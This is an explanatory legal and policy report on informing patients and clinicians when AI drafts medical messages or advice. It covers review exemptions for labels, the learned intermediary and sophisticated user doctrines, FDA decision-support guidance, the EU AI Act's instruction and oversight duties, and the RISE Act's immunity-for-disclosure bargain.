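|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews them, no label | 47 | 47 |
| Nobody reviews them, label | 71 | 64 |
| A doctor reviews them, label | 47 | 43 |

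The doctors correct 24 of the 71 errors. The other 47 reach patients who, under the exemption, don't know that an AI wrote the first draft.

Even this poor reviewing does more for safety than the label. Labelled messages that nobody reviewed would be as safe as reviewed, unlabelled ones only if the label helped patients catch about a third of the errors. That would be hard for patients, who might have to realize, for example, that a message about a sore leg should have mentioned a blood clot.

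But a hospital can both review messages and label them. On these assumptions, labelling the reviewed messages would stop four or five more errors, but would also put the label on 953 messages without a dangerous error. If only one draft in 100 contained a dangerous error, about seven errors in 1,000 messages would get past the doctors, and the label would stop fewer than one of them. That calculation assumes doctors would still miss the same share of errors, but they may miss a larger share when errors are rare.

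### What patients want to know

The safety benefit of labelling reviewed messages looks modest, but patients also want to know for other reasons. Platt, Nong and colleagues surveyed 2,021 American adults in 2023 for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024). Of the respondents, 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important, and only 4.8% said "not at all true". The question covered AI in healthcare generally, so some of these people might not care about a letter their doctor had checked.

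Other studies suggest that patients don't regard review as a substitute for disclosure. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents that explain medical research to patients, respondents wanted human oversight and also wanted to know about the AI. They trusted documents most when humans worked alone and least when no human took part. In the focus groups of *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, one participant wanted to know about AI in portal messages before seeing the doctor, to have time to think it over. But the patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* who called AI his doctor's tool saw no need to be told.

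Patients may still like a message less once they know AI was involved. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Each reply was written by either a human or an AI. The researchers told participants that a human wrote it, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it, and the author they named was not always the real one.

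Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. But they rated replies labelled as AI-written 0.13 points lower than replies labelled as human-written and 0.09 points lower than unlabelled ones. When told that an AI had written the reply, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% when told a human had written it and 81% when told nothing. The drop did not depend on how serious the topic was.

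Unlabelled replies did about as well as replies labelled as human. Cavalier and colleagues think this may be because patients assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a patient who gets an unlabelled letter under the review exemption probably believes his doctor wrote it.

Participants also ranked five possible labels. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke's health system decided to adopt it. Patients may like this gentle wording partly because it tells them so little. "Automated tools" could mean a spell checker, and "written by Dr. T." is hard to defend if the doctor sent the AI's draft unchanged.

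### The case for the exemption

The main argument for the exemption is that the reviewer takes responsibility. A doctor who sends a letter is responsible for it, whoever drafted it, and people have long signed letters that secretaries or junior colleagues wrote. The learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker can warn the doctor instead of the patient, relies on similar trust in the professional's judgment.

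Holding the doctor responsible works best if she actually made the decision. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that she may have accepted the AI's decision without realizing it. The patient also doesn't learn that a tool may have caused the mistake. If the same tool misleads ten doctors in the same way, ten patients may each blame their own doctor, and only a hospital that keeps good records will see the pattern.

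Another argument is that labels may make patients distrust good advice. In the Duke experiment, the label lowered satisfaction whether an AI or a human had written the reply, so patients were reacting to the label itself. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* found similarly that people trusted a doctor less when they knew the doctor used AI for diagnosis, even as a supporting tool. If a few of the 953 patients in the worked example ignored sound advice because of a label, the harm could cancel out the benefit of stopping four or five errors.

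Nobody knows whether patients would do that. Cavalier and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether patients followed the advice. They concluded that the small drop in satisfaction was no reason to hide the use of AI. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better*, a commentary on a review of AI communication in healthcare, notes that none of the studies in the review measured trust directly.

The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to pay for human review, because they can omit the label only if a clinician reads the message. This may be the best argument for the exemption, since review seems to prevent more errors than labels do. But a hospital can get the same exemption for a poor review as for a good one, and a poor one is easy to defend because California doesn't define "reviewed". The Commission's requirement to examine the substance and check the facts would give hospitals a better incentive.

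California could also keep the incentive to review messages and still tell patients that AI was used. It could require the "generated by AI" disclaimer on unreviewed messages and let hospitals replace it with "drafted by AI and reviewed by Dr. T." once she has checked the text. Hospitals would still have a reason to pay for the review, because patients would probably prefer the second label. The Medical Board described a rule close to this one in 2024.

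## Why may a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, and does the reason hold for AI?

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts generally let a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, because patients can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, who can weigh its dangers against what she knows about the patient. These reasons apply fairly well to an AI tool if a doctor chose it, knows how it fails and can check its answers, but poorly if the AI advises patients directly or acts alone. No court seems to have applied the doctrine to an AI system as of December 2026.

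Like the exemptions for reviewed messages, the doctrine leaves the patient uninformed because a professional is expected to protect him. But a drug maker is exempt only if it tells the doctor about the dangers.

### How the rule began

A company that sells a dangerous product in the United States usually has to warn the people it can expect to use it. The phrase "learned intermediary" seems to have entered the law through the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals ruling that later courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, a drug doctors widely prescribed for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. The first journal article on this side effect appeared almost a year after she started. The maker added the risk to its product card in 1960 but didn't write to all doctors until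 January 1963, a month after she stopped.

The maker argued that it owed no warning about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold in shops, because a label telling allergic people to avoid an ingredient doesn't help those who don't know about their allergy. The Eighth Circuit answered that a prescription drug reaches the patient through a doctor, and a doctor who knows about the side effect and its early symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury. So the court first used the doctor's position as a reason to require a warning from a company that claimed it owed none.

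The maker also blamed Cornish's doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature. The judges rejected this too, because if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever the doctors did. The jury could also have found that doctors didn't regularly look at product cards. An AI company that mentions a known weakness only in a technical document that few clinicians open would have the same problem.

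In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom explained the doctrine more fully and then refused to apply it. A nurse had given eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine at a county clinic in Mission, Texas. No doctor was present. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist down, and a jury found that the vaccine had caused the disease. Wyeth had packed a leaflet about the danger with every vial. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses didn't pass such warnings on to families.

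Wyeth argued that it had warned the Texas health department and that the law required no more for a prescription drug. Judge Wisdom agreed that a maker normally has to warn only the prescriber, because her choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". But nobody at the clinic had made such a judgment about Anita, so Wyeth had to warn her parents or make sure that the health department did.

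Wyeth also said it hadn't known how the clinic would give out the vaccine. The court held the company to an expert's knowledge of its own industry. One of Wyeth's witnesses had testified that the industry knew most people got this vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. The LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* traces this exception to a 1968 case about another polio vaccination.

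The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US law by judges, lawyers and scholars, includes both the rule and its limit. Under section 6(d), a drug or device is defective if the maker fails to give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who can reduce the risk. The maker must also warn the patient if it "knows or has reason to know" that the providers won't be able to do so.

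### The doctor gets the full warning

The Texas Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for prescription drugs in 2012. Patricia Hamilton had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and her doctor prescribed infusions of Remicade. During the first infusion, a nurse showed her a video from the drug's maker, Centocor. The video didn't mention lupus-like syndrome, a side effect that Hamilton later said the drug had caused. A jury found for her and her husband, and the trial court awarded them about $4.6 million. Justice Green (2012), in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton*, overturned the entire award and held that Centocor owed its warning to the doctors who prescribed the drug.

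The leaflet in the drug's package named the syndrome, told those doctors to stop treatment if its symptoms appeared, and reported how many patients in the trials had developed it. It also reported that 49% of patients on the drug formed certain antibodies, compared with 21% on a placebo. A prominent warning said that infusions could kill patients with tuberculosis and told doctors to test for the disease first. The video, by contrast, told patients that adverse reactions were extremely rare.

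The learned intermediary doctrine changes who receives the warning but doesn't reduce what it must contain. Green wrote that the maker remains liable to the patient if its warning to the doctor is inadequate or misleading. If a company selling a diagnostic AI wanted the same protection, its equivalent of the drug leaflet would be a full disclosure of the AI's limits, including error rates for different kinds of patient. The RISE Act, a US bill, would offer AI developers similar protection in return for disclosure.

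Texas judges had explained in an earlier case that the warning should go through the doctor because it was better for patients to hear about the risks from their own physician, not because drug makers couldn't reach patients. Centocor also argued in its defence that too many warnings can confuse people and frighten them away from drugs they need. That resembles the worry that AI labels lead patients to reject good advice.

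The doctor then has to pass the drug warning on to her patient, which Green points out is a legal duty in Texas. With AI, this step may be missing, because doctors seldom mention the software they consult and may not have to. If courts let an AI company warn only the doctor, the warning could fail to reach the patient.

The doctrine also covers only danger. A maker could warn the doctor perfectly about errors, and the patient might still not know whose opinion he is hearing or whether an advertiser pays for the tool.

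### Where courts have limited the rule

The doctrine makes less sense if the company persuades the patient first. Wyeth advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the arm, on television and in women's magazines. Women who sued the company said the advertisements praised the product's convenience and left out the pain and scarring of removal. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, Justice O'Hern (1999) accepted their account for the purposes of the appeal and wrote for the New Jersey Supreme Court that the law was "based on images of health care that no longer exist". A maker that markets a drug directly to patients can be liable to them if it doesn't warn them properly. Courts presume that its warnings are adequate if they comply with the federal drug regulator's rules, unless the patient shows otherwise.

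Few courts followed New Jersey. By 2012, according to Green, at least five jurisdictions had declined to adopt the exception. Texas left the question open because Hamilton saw the video only after she had agreed to the drug and started the infusion.

West Virginia went much further and rejected the whole doctrine. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) held that drug makers have the same duty to warn consumers as other manufacturers. The case concerned Nancy Gellner, who died three days after she started taking Propulsid, which her doctor had prescribed and also given her as free samples from the maker. Davis disputed the common claim that nearly every state had adopted the doctrine. She found 22 that had, counting only rulings by states' highest courts, plus one statute.

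Justice Maynard's concurring opinion in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007) is the most relevant to AI. He imagined a patient who sues both his small-town doctor and the maker of a heavily advertised drug. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker would be dismissed from the lawsuit, leaving the doctor as the only defendant. Some doctors share this concern, and the Texas Medical Association asked the court in the Remicade case to reject the doctrine.

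Justice Albright dissented in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), calling the majority "exceptionally shortsighted". West Virginia's legislature later reversed the ruling by statute. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which favours the doctrine, quotes the court in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly* as stating that every state has now adopted the doctrine in some form.

Even if a warning was inadequate, the patient has to prove that a better one would have made a difference. Hamilton couldn't, because she had no evidence that it would have changed her doctors' decisions to prescribe. *Dearinger*, a case brought by a man who had a stroke, failed for the same reason, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026). In *Himes v. Somatics*, a federal court asked the California Supreme Court whether a patient must always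 show that a stronger warning would have changed what the doctor prescribed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest*, the California court held in 2024 that the patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on, and that a sensible person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

This could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use a triage tool, and the maker hid that it does badly with older patients. A doctor there would have used the tool even if she had known, because she had no choice. Under the older approach, the maker could argue that its silence changed nothing, and that argument gets stronger as doctors have less freedom to choose. The Californian approach would help the patient only if the doctor would have told him about the tool's weakness and he could have refused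 its use.

### The sophisticated user doctrine

Another US rule, the sophisticated user doctrine, does shrink the warning. A maker need not warn trained users of dangers they know or should know, so a company that sells strong acid to industrial chemists doesn't have to tell them that it burns skin.

The starting point is section 388 of the American Law Institute's earlier *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which Wisdom treated as the general rule that sellers must warn foreseeable users. The comments to that section help courts decide whether a supplier may leave the warning to someone else. Green describes how the Texas Supreme Court used them in 2004, in a case about flint for sandblasting. The supplier argued that the employers who bought the flint already knew its dangers, so it didn't have to warn their workers. The court listed six things to weigh:

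- how dangerous the product is
- what people use it for
- the form of any warnings the supplier gave
- how reliably the buyer would pass information on
- the size of the risk
- how hard it would be for the supplier to warn every user directly

The court sent the case back for a new trial because nobody had shown whether flint suppliers' warnings could effectively reach the workers who did the blasting. The employers' expertise wasn't enough to decide the case, because it was the workers who breathed the dust.

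With prescription drugs, Texas courts start from the rule that warning the prescriber is enough, rather than weighing these factors case by case. With other products, a supplier has to show that relying on an intermediary was reasonable. Green cites an older Texas case about soda bottle caps, in which the question was whether the bottling company had the training, the knowledge and the ability to pass the warning on.

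The two doctrines can also combine. According to a summary of the 1998 Restatement by the law firm Reed Smith (1998), makers have to warn health-care providers about risks unless those risks are obvious or generally known. So a drug maker can address its warning to the doctor and also leave out what doctors generally know.

Suppose a medical AI assistant has two weaknesses. Like other language models, it sometimes invents references. It also recommends doses that are too high for patients with failing kidneys, a problem that only the maker's own tests have revealed. A court might well decide that doctors who use such tools should know about the invented references, so the maker could leave out that warning. It would still have to warn about the doses, because medical training wouldn't reveal that problem. An update could also add a new weakness overnight, before the profession could generally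 know about it.

AI companies would probably prefer to call doctors sophisticated users, because that defence depends on what a trained person should have known. In Cornish's case, by contrast, the maker's argument that her doctors should have read the journals failed. Like the sophisticated user doctrine, the EU's obviousness exception depends on what the average member of a trained audience would realise. But the exception removes only the identity notice, while the doctrine removes warnings about danger.

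The sophisticated user doctrine seems fairest when the trained person is the one who might get hurt, as when a chemist forgets what she knows about acid and burns her own hands. If a doctor forgets what she knows about language models, the harm falls on her patient, who may never have known anything about these models.

### Do the reasons hold for AI?

Etkin and Joralemon (2026) suggest in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect companies whose medical AI is used by clinicians, but not those whose AI advises patients directly. They cite no ruling that applies the doctrine to AI, and they describe the liability of AI developers in the second case as unsettled.

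The doctrine assumes that the professional has adequate information, judges the individual case, controls access to the product and has a relationship with the patient. The table shows whether those assumptions hold in four settings.

| Assumption | A clinician uses the AI | The AI advises patients | A hospital configures the AI | The AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professional has adequate information | Only if the maker discloses how the tool fails | Rarely, since she may not know he asked it | Only if the hospital also shares its settings | Nobody uses it before the AI acts |
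| She judges the individual case | Yes, if she has time and evidence to check | Only if he brings her the advice | Partly, since the settings affect what she sees | No |
| She controls access | Yes, for a tool she chose | Only where he needs a prescription | No, the hospital does | No |
| She has a relationship with the patient | Yes | Perhaps, but it plays no part in the advice | Yes, but the people who chose the settings don't | Perhaps, from an earlier visit |

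The case for extending the learned intermediary doctrine to AI is strongest when a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant about a blood thinner. She chose to use the tool, she knows the patient, and she decides what reaches him. But because she is the user, the ordinary rule would also direct the warning to her. The doctrine would matter mainly if the patient sued because nobody had warned him.

The main objection to applying the learned intermediary doctrine to AI is that clinicians can't check an AI system the way they can check a drug. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that the doctrine expects the clinician to be better than the maker at judging what a warning means for one patient. When a language model invents a convincing chain of evidence, the developer is better placed than the clinician to spot the failure. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the doctrine a useful analogy that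 becomes strained when a clinician can't independently verify the system.

This objection is partly right. Doctors can't verify most drugs either. Hamilton's doctors didn't repeat the Remicade trials, but they could use the results because the leaflet reported them. A doctor could use an AI's error rates in the same way without understanding how the model works. But a leaflet can't easily teach her to recognise an error in a particular answer. Remicade's leaflet told doctors which symptoms would show that something was wrong. An invented study in a fluent answer gives no such sign, so she would have to look it up, and Biro and colleagues found that doctors who review AI drafts often miss errors.

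*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* also argues that the practical reason for the doctrine no longer applies. Drug makers once had no good way to talk to patients, but an AI company can add a sentence to any screen or letter its software produces, at almost no cost. It therefore needs a reason other than difficulty for not informing patients directly.

There is still a reasonable argument for protecting companies. A company that had to warn every patient whose doctor consulted its tool might not sell the tool at all. Stanford HAI (2024) warns that exaggerated fears about liability can make hospitals too cautious about AI, and notes that older decision-support software has prevented injuries.

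But protecting the company leaves the doctor exposed to liability, as Maynard feared. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts hold the doctor responsible when an AI only assists her. It adds that courts might one day also find her negligent for not using a tool that would have prevented a mistake. Stanford HAI also expects that tools with a human in the loop may shift liability towards hospitals and practitioners. If the doctor will be held responsible, she has a strong claim to know what the maker knows about the tool.

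The doctrine would protect the company only from claims that it failed to warn. The 1998 Restatement treats defective design separately, so if an AI doubles a dose because of a programming mistake, the patient can still argue that the product was badly made, however thoroughly the company warned his doctor.

**The AI advises patients directly.** Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 test in which a chatbot told researchers it was safe to combine Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. The combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Current chatbots are much better but can still be wrong, and no doctor sees the answer before the patient does. With no intermediary, the maker has a duty to warn the patient directly, as in the polio case.

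Patients still need a doctor to get most drugs, as a chatbot company might point out, so a patient who wants verapamil has to ask someone who can spot the problem. But patients can stop taking a drug without asking anyone. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop his blood thinner, he can do it that night, and his doctor may find out only after he has a stroke.

People act on such advice. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults cited by Etkin and Joralemon, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of it. Their doctors often don't know. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

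Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask every patient whether he has consulted a chatbot about his medicines or symptoms. This seems sensible and takes little effort, but it shouldn't make the doctor the chatbot company's intermediary, even if the screen tells users to "ask your doctor". She didn't choose the chatbot, and the company has told her nothing about its weaknesses. She hears about the advice only if the patient answers honestly, perhaps weeks after he acted on it.

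In May 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can count as a product when someone sues over its design. The ruling was about design, so it didn't decide who should get a warning. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review the ruling.

**A hospital configures the AI.** Suppose a hospital buys software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As delivered, the software misses 10 cases in 100. The doctors complain about false alarms, so the hospital raises the alert threshold, and the software now misses 20. A doctor who has read the maker's warnings still believes it misses 10, so she is too reassured when it gives no alert.

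The doctor's medical judgment is intact, but she lacks a fact that only the hospital has. The maker can't warn her about a setting it didn't choose, but it can warn the hospital about the effects of changing the threshold. Section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement leaves room for this, because it covers both prescribers and "other health-care providers" who are in a position to reduce the risk. Courts have sometimes required warnings to people other than doctors too. Reed Smith's *One Headcount To Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey of state law, cites a 2003 Alabama ruling that a device maker had to warn both the physicians and the perfusionists who used its device. Perfusionists run the machine that replaces the heart and lungs during surgery.

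Warning the hospital alone isn't enough either. Wyeth warned a health department, which had no contact with Anita's family, and the warning never got past the clinic. The questions from the bottle cap case fit better, namely whether the hospital understands the software and whether it can get the warning to the doctors who rely on it. A maker could make it more likely that the warning reaches doctors by requiring in its contract that the hospital show them the current threshold and miss rate. It could also build that display into the software, so doctors would see it even if the hospital forgot to show them.

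Some AI systems now act without a doctor. In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for certain medicines, excluding controlled drugs. In radiology, AI can pick out normal scans that no doctor then reads. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Shifting Liability* that companies selling such systems could lose the learned intermediary defence. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023) cites a similar proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues, who would make the creator of an autonomous AI liable for harm if the clinic used it properly, and leave clinicians liable where they can evaluate the AI's output for themselves.

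A company that renews prescriptions could argue that a doctor already judged the patient when she first prescribed the drug. That argument works for a healthy patient on a stable dose, but not for one whose kidneys have since failed, because a renewal is supposed to catch that change. The company would do better to clearly warn the patient which new symptoms or diagnoses mean he should see a doctor before taking the next dose.

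The hardest cases involve AI systems that act alone in practice, though a doctor formally approves their work. Suppose a doctor signs 200 AI-written replies in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The AI company will argue that she is the learned intermediary, while a patient's lawyer will argue that the company, like Wyeth, had reason to know that nobody was making an individual judgment about each patient.

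Later courts have mostly read the polio exception narrowly. Green notes that the federal appeals court that decided Reyes later limited the exception to cases without a doctor-patient relationship. The court refused to apply it to a child whose own doctor prescribed a vaccine that the doctor's nurse then gave in the office. Under that reading, the doctor with 200 replies probably protects the AI company, because each patient has a relationship with her. She probably doesn't under Wisdom's original reasoning, because the relationship matters only if she uses it to make a judgment. Wisdom's reasoning suits AI better, because an AI company can know more about its customers than Wyeth did. Wyeth had to infer what happened in county clinics from common knowledge in its industry, while an AI company's logs may show how long each doctor looked at a reply before approving it.

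## What must AI makers tell professionals about a tool's limits?

When lawmakers excuse AI makers from other duties because the users are professionals, they often require the makers to disclose more about their tools' limits in return. In the United States, a company can sell some medical software without going through the device regulator if clinicians can check the basis for each recommendation. A Senate bill, the RISE Act, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if the developers published how the tools work and fail. The EU will require detailed instructions for high-risk AI but has postponed the requirement. A US rule on predictive tools in patients' records is about to lose its disclosure requirements, partly because officials concluded that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures.

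### Medical software outside the FDA's device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
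- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January with a minor correction to the 6 January version. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

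The third criterion covers only software for professionals. A program that uses a patient's record to list asthma treatments for his doctor can stay outside the device rules, but one that shows the patient the same list is a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, so it may never review the patient's version, though it keeps the power to do so. Congress has in effect let the clinician's judgment replace the regulator's. That is reasonable only if she has the information she needs to judge the software's advice, which the fourth criterion is meant to ensure.

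To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies disclose:

- what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients
- what information it needs, how to obtain that information and how good it must be
- how the company developed the algorithm, in plain language, and what data it used, so that a clinician can judge whether those patients resemble hers
- the results of the studies that tested it, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies a lot
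- anything unusual about the case at hand, such as a missing or unexpected test result

Companies may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also wants companies to put the facts that matter most for the decision first, to avoid information overload.

The FDA expects makers to give clinicians more than a summary of a program's performance. In one of its examples, a program uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, to suggest follow-up options. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and supplies a performance summary. The FDA still classes the program as a device because clinicians can't see which items in the record it used, whether the maker tested it on cases other than its training cases, or which facts most influenced a suggestion.

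Suppose two AI assistants advise a hospital doctor on blood thinners for a man with failing kidneys. The first lists three drugs in order of preference. The second gives the same list but adds the kidney test it used, the guideline passage behind each option, a note that his weight is missing from the record, and a warning that few patients in the validation study had kidneys as bad as his. Probably only the second would meet the fourth criterion. The doctor might choose the same drug either way, but with the second assistant she would know to check his weight first.

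If the assistant is a language model, the passage it cites may have had little influence on its answer. This is less of a problem because the doctor can still check whether the passage supports the answer.

The FDA's list does not include interest disclosure, so a company could follow every recommendation without revealing who pays for the tool.

### Why urgent uses fail the test

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations. A fuller explanation wouldn't help a clinician who has no time to read it, so a sepsis alarm still counts as a device however well its maker documents it.

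The FDA can therefore treat similar predictions differently. It does not intend to regulate the software in the left-hand column if that software meets the other criteria.

| Left alone | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
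| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, calls this part of the FDA's guidance controversial. It notes that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute as evidence on automation bias. A newer simulation by Biro and colleagues supports the FDA's general concern, since each error in the AI drafts was missed by most of the doctors. But it didn't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

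The more serious weakness is that the FDA considers how urgent the task is but not how busy the clinician is. In its examples of software that passes, it assumes the intended user has enough time to study the sources. A doctor with two minutes per patient may have no more time to check a routine recommendation than an urgent one.

In January, the FDA also relaxed its 2022 guidance, which had required software to offer more than one option. The agency now intends to leave alone software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", though the firm doesn't see it as a fundamental shift.

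Companies still have to meet the disclosure criterion. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises that the FDA now expects clear, accessible documentation from companies that want to keep their software outside the device rules. This is sensible, because a doctor who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives on the screen to make her question it.

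### Instructions and oversight under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output and use it properly. High-risk systems include many medical devices, tools that help judges interpret the law, and tools that help employers choose between job applicants. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, the input data it needs and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

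Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

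The instructions go to the deployer, which is the hospital in the case of the hospital doctor's diagnostic system. The provider could therefore fully comply with Article 13 without the doctor ever seeing them. Similarly, Wyeth's polio vaccine warning reached the clinic's nurses but not Anita Reyes's family. Article 14 reduces this danger by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, which a doctor can't do if nobody has explained them to her.

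None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the first group to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Since August 2026, the provider of a diagnostic system for trained clinicians in the EU has been able to omit the notice that they are dealing with an AI, but it won't have to give them the AI Act's fuller instructions for another two years. EU medical device law already requires instructions on a device's purpose, performance and risks. Programmers will usually get nothing from Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, because an ordinary coding assistant isn't a high-risk system.

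### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act, S. 2081) would offer developers more in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on 12 June 2025. Under the bill, a developer that published enough about its AI product would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors when a "learned professional" used it to serve a client.

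A learned professional has specialised training, holds a federal or state licence or certificate, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools. Doctors and lawyers would normally qualify, but most programmers wouldn't, because they don't need a licence to work. The requirement of independent judgment could also exclude some uses by doctors, such as signing 200 AI-written replies in an hour.

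Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish two documents, and then maintain them:

- **A model card**, which describes the training data, the tests, the product's performance, its intended uses and limits, and the safeguards against errors.
- **A model specification**, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the product's answers.

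The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. A technical file that nobody opens might well fail that standard, like the product card in Cornish's case.

These requirements go further than the FDA's recommendations. A published system prompt could disclose a commercial interest, such as an instruction to favour an advertiser's drug. But the model card requirement is weaker than it looks, because a card only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. If every company publishes vague cards, a vague card meets the requirement.

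The immunity would override state-law claims. It wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and it wouldn't apply when a patient used a chatbot without a professional. It would still be much broader than the learned intermediary doctrine, which protects a maker only from claims that it failed to warn. The bill's definition of an error includes a product's failure to do what it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". A developer could therefore be immune when a product didn't work as advertised, unless it knew the advertisement was false.

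A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its assistant recommends overdoses for patients with failing kidneys. If the assistant harms a patient on 15 March, the company keeps its immunity unless a court finds that it was reckless to leave the assistant running unchanged. If the company hasn't updated its documents by 31 March and another patient suffers an overdose on 10 April, it can lose its immunity.

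But the developer loses immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. It could argue that the second patient's doctor never looked at the model card, so an update would have changed nothing. A developer that failed to update would therefore be better protected from liability if fewer professionals read model cards.

### Who would bear the risk

Lummis argues that the bill would not give AI companies blanket immunity. She says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that it would let professionals make informed choices about tools while leaving them "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". Her office adds that developers now face different liability rules in each state, even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that this discourages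 investment.

The best argument for the bill may be that it would encourage companies to be candid about their products' failures. Under ordinary liability rules, a company that publishes a list of those failures gives patients' lawyers evidence to use against the company. Immunity would remove that reason to keep quiet. Doctors could then compare products by their weaknesses, and researchers could check the published claims.

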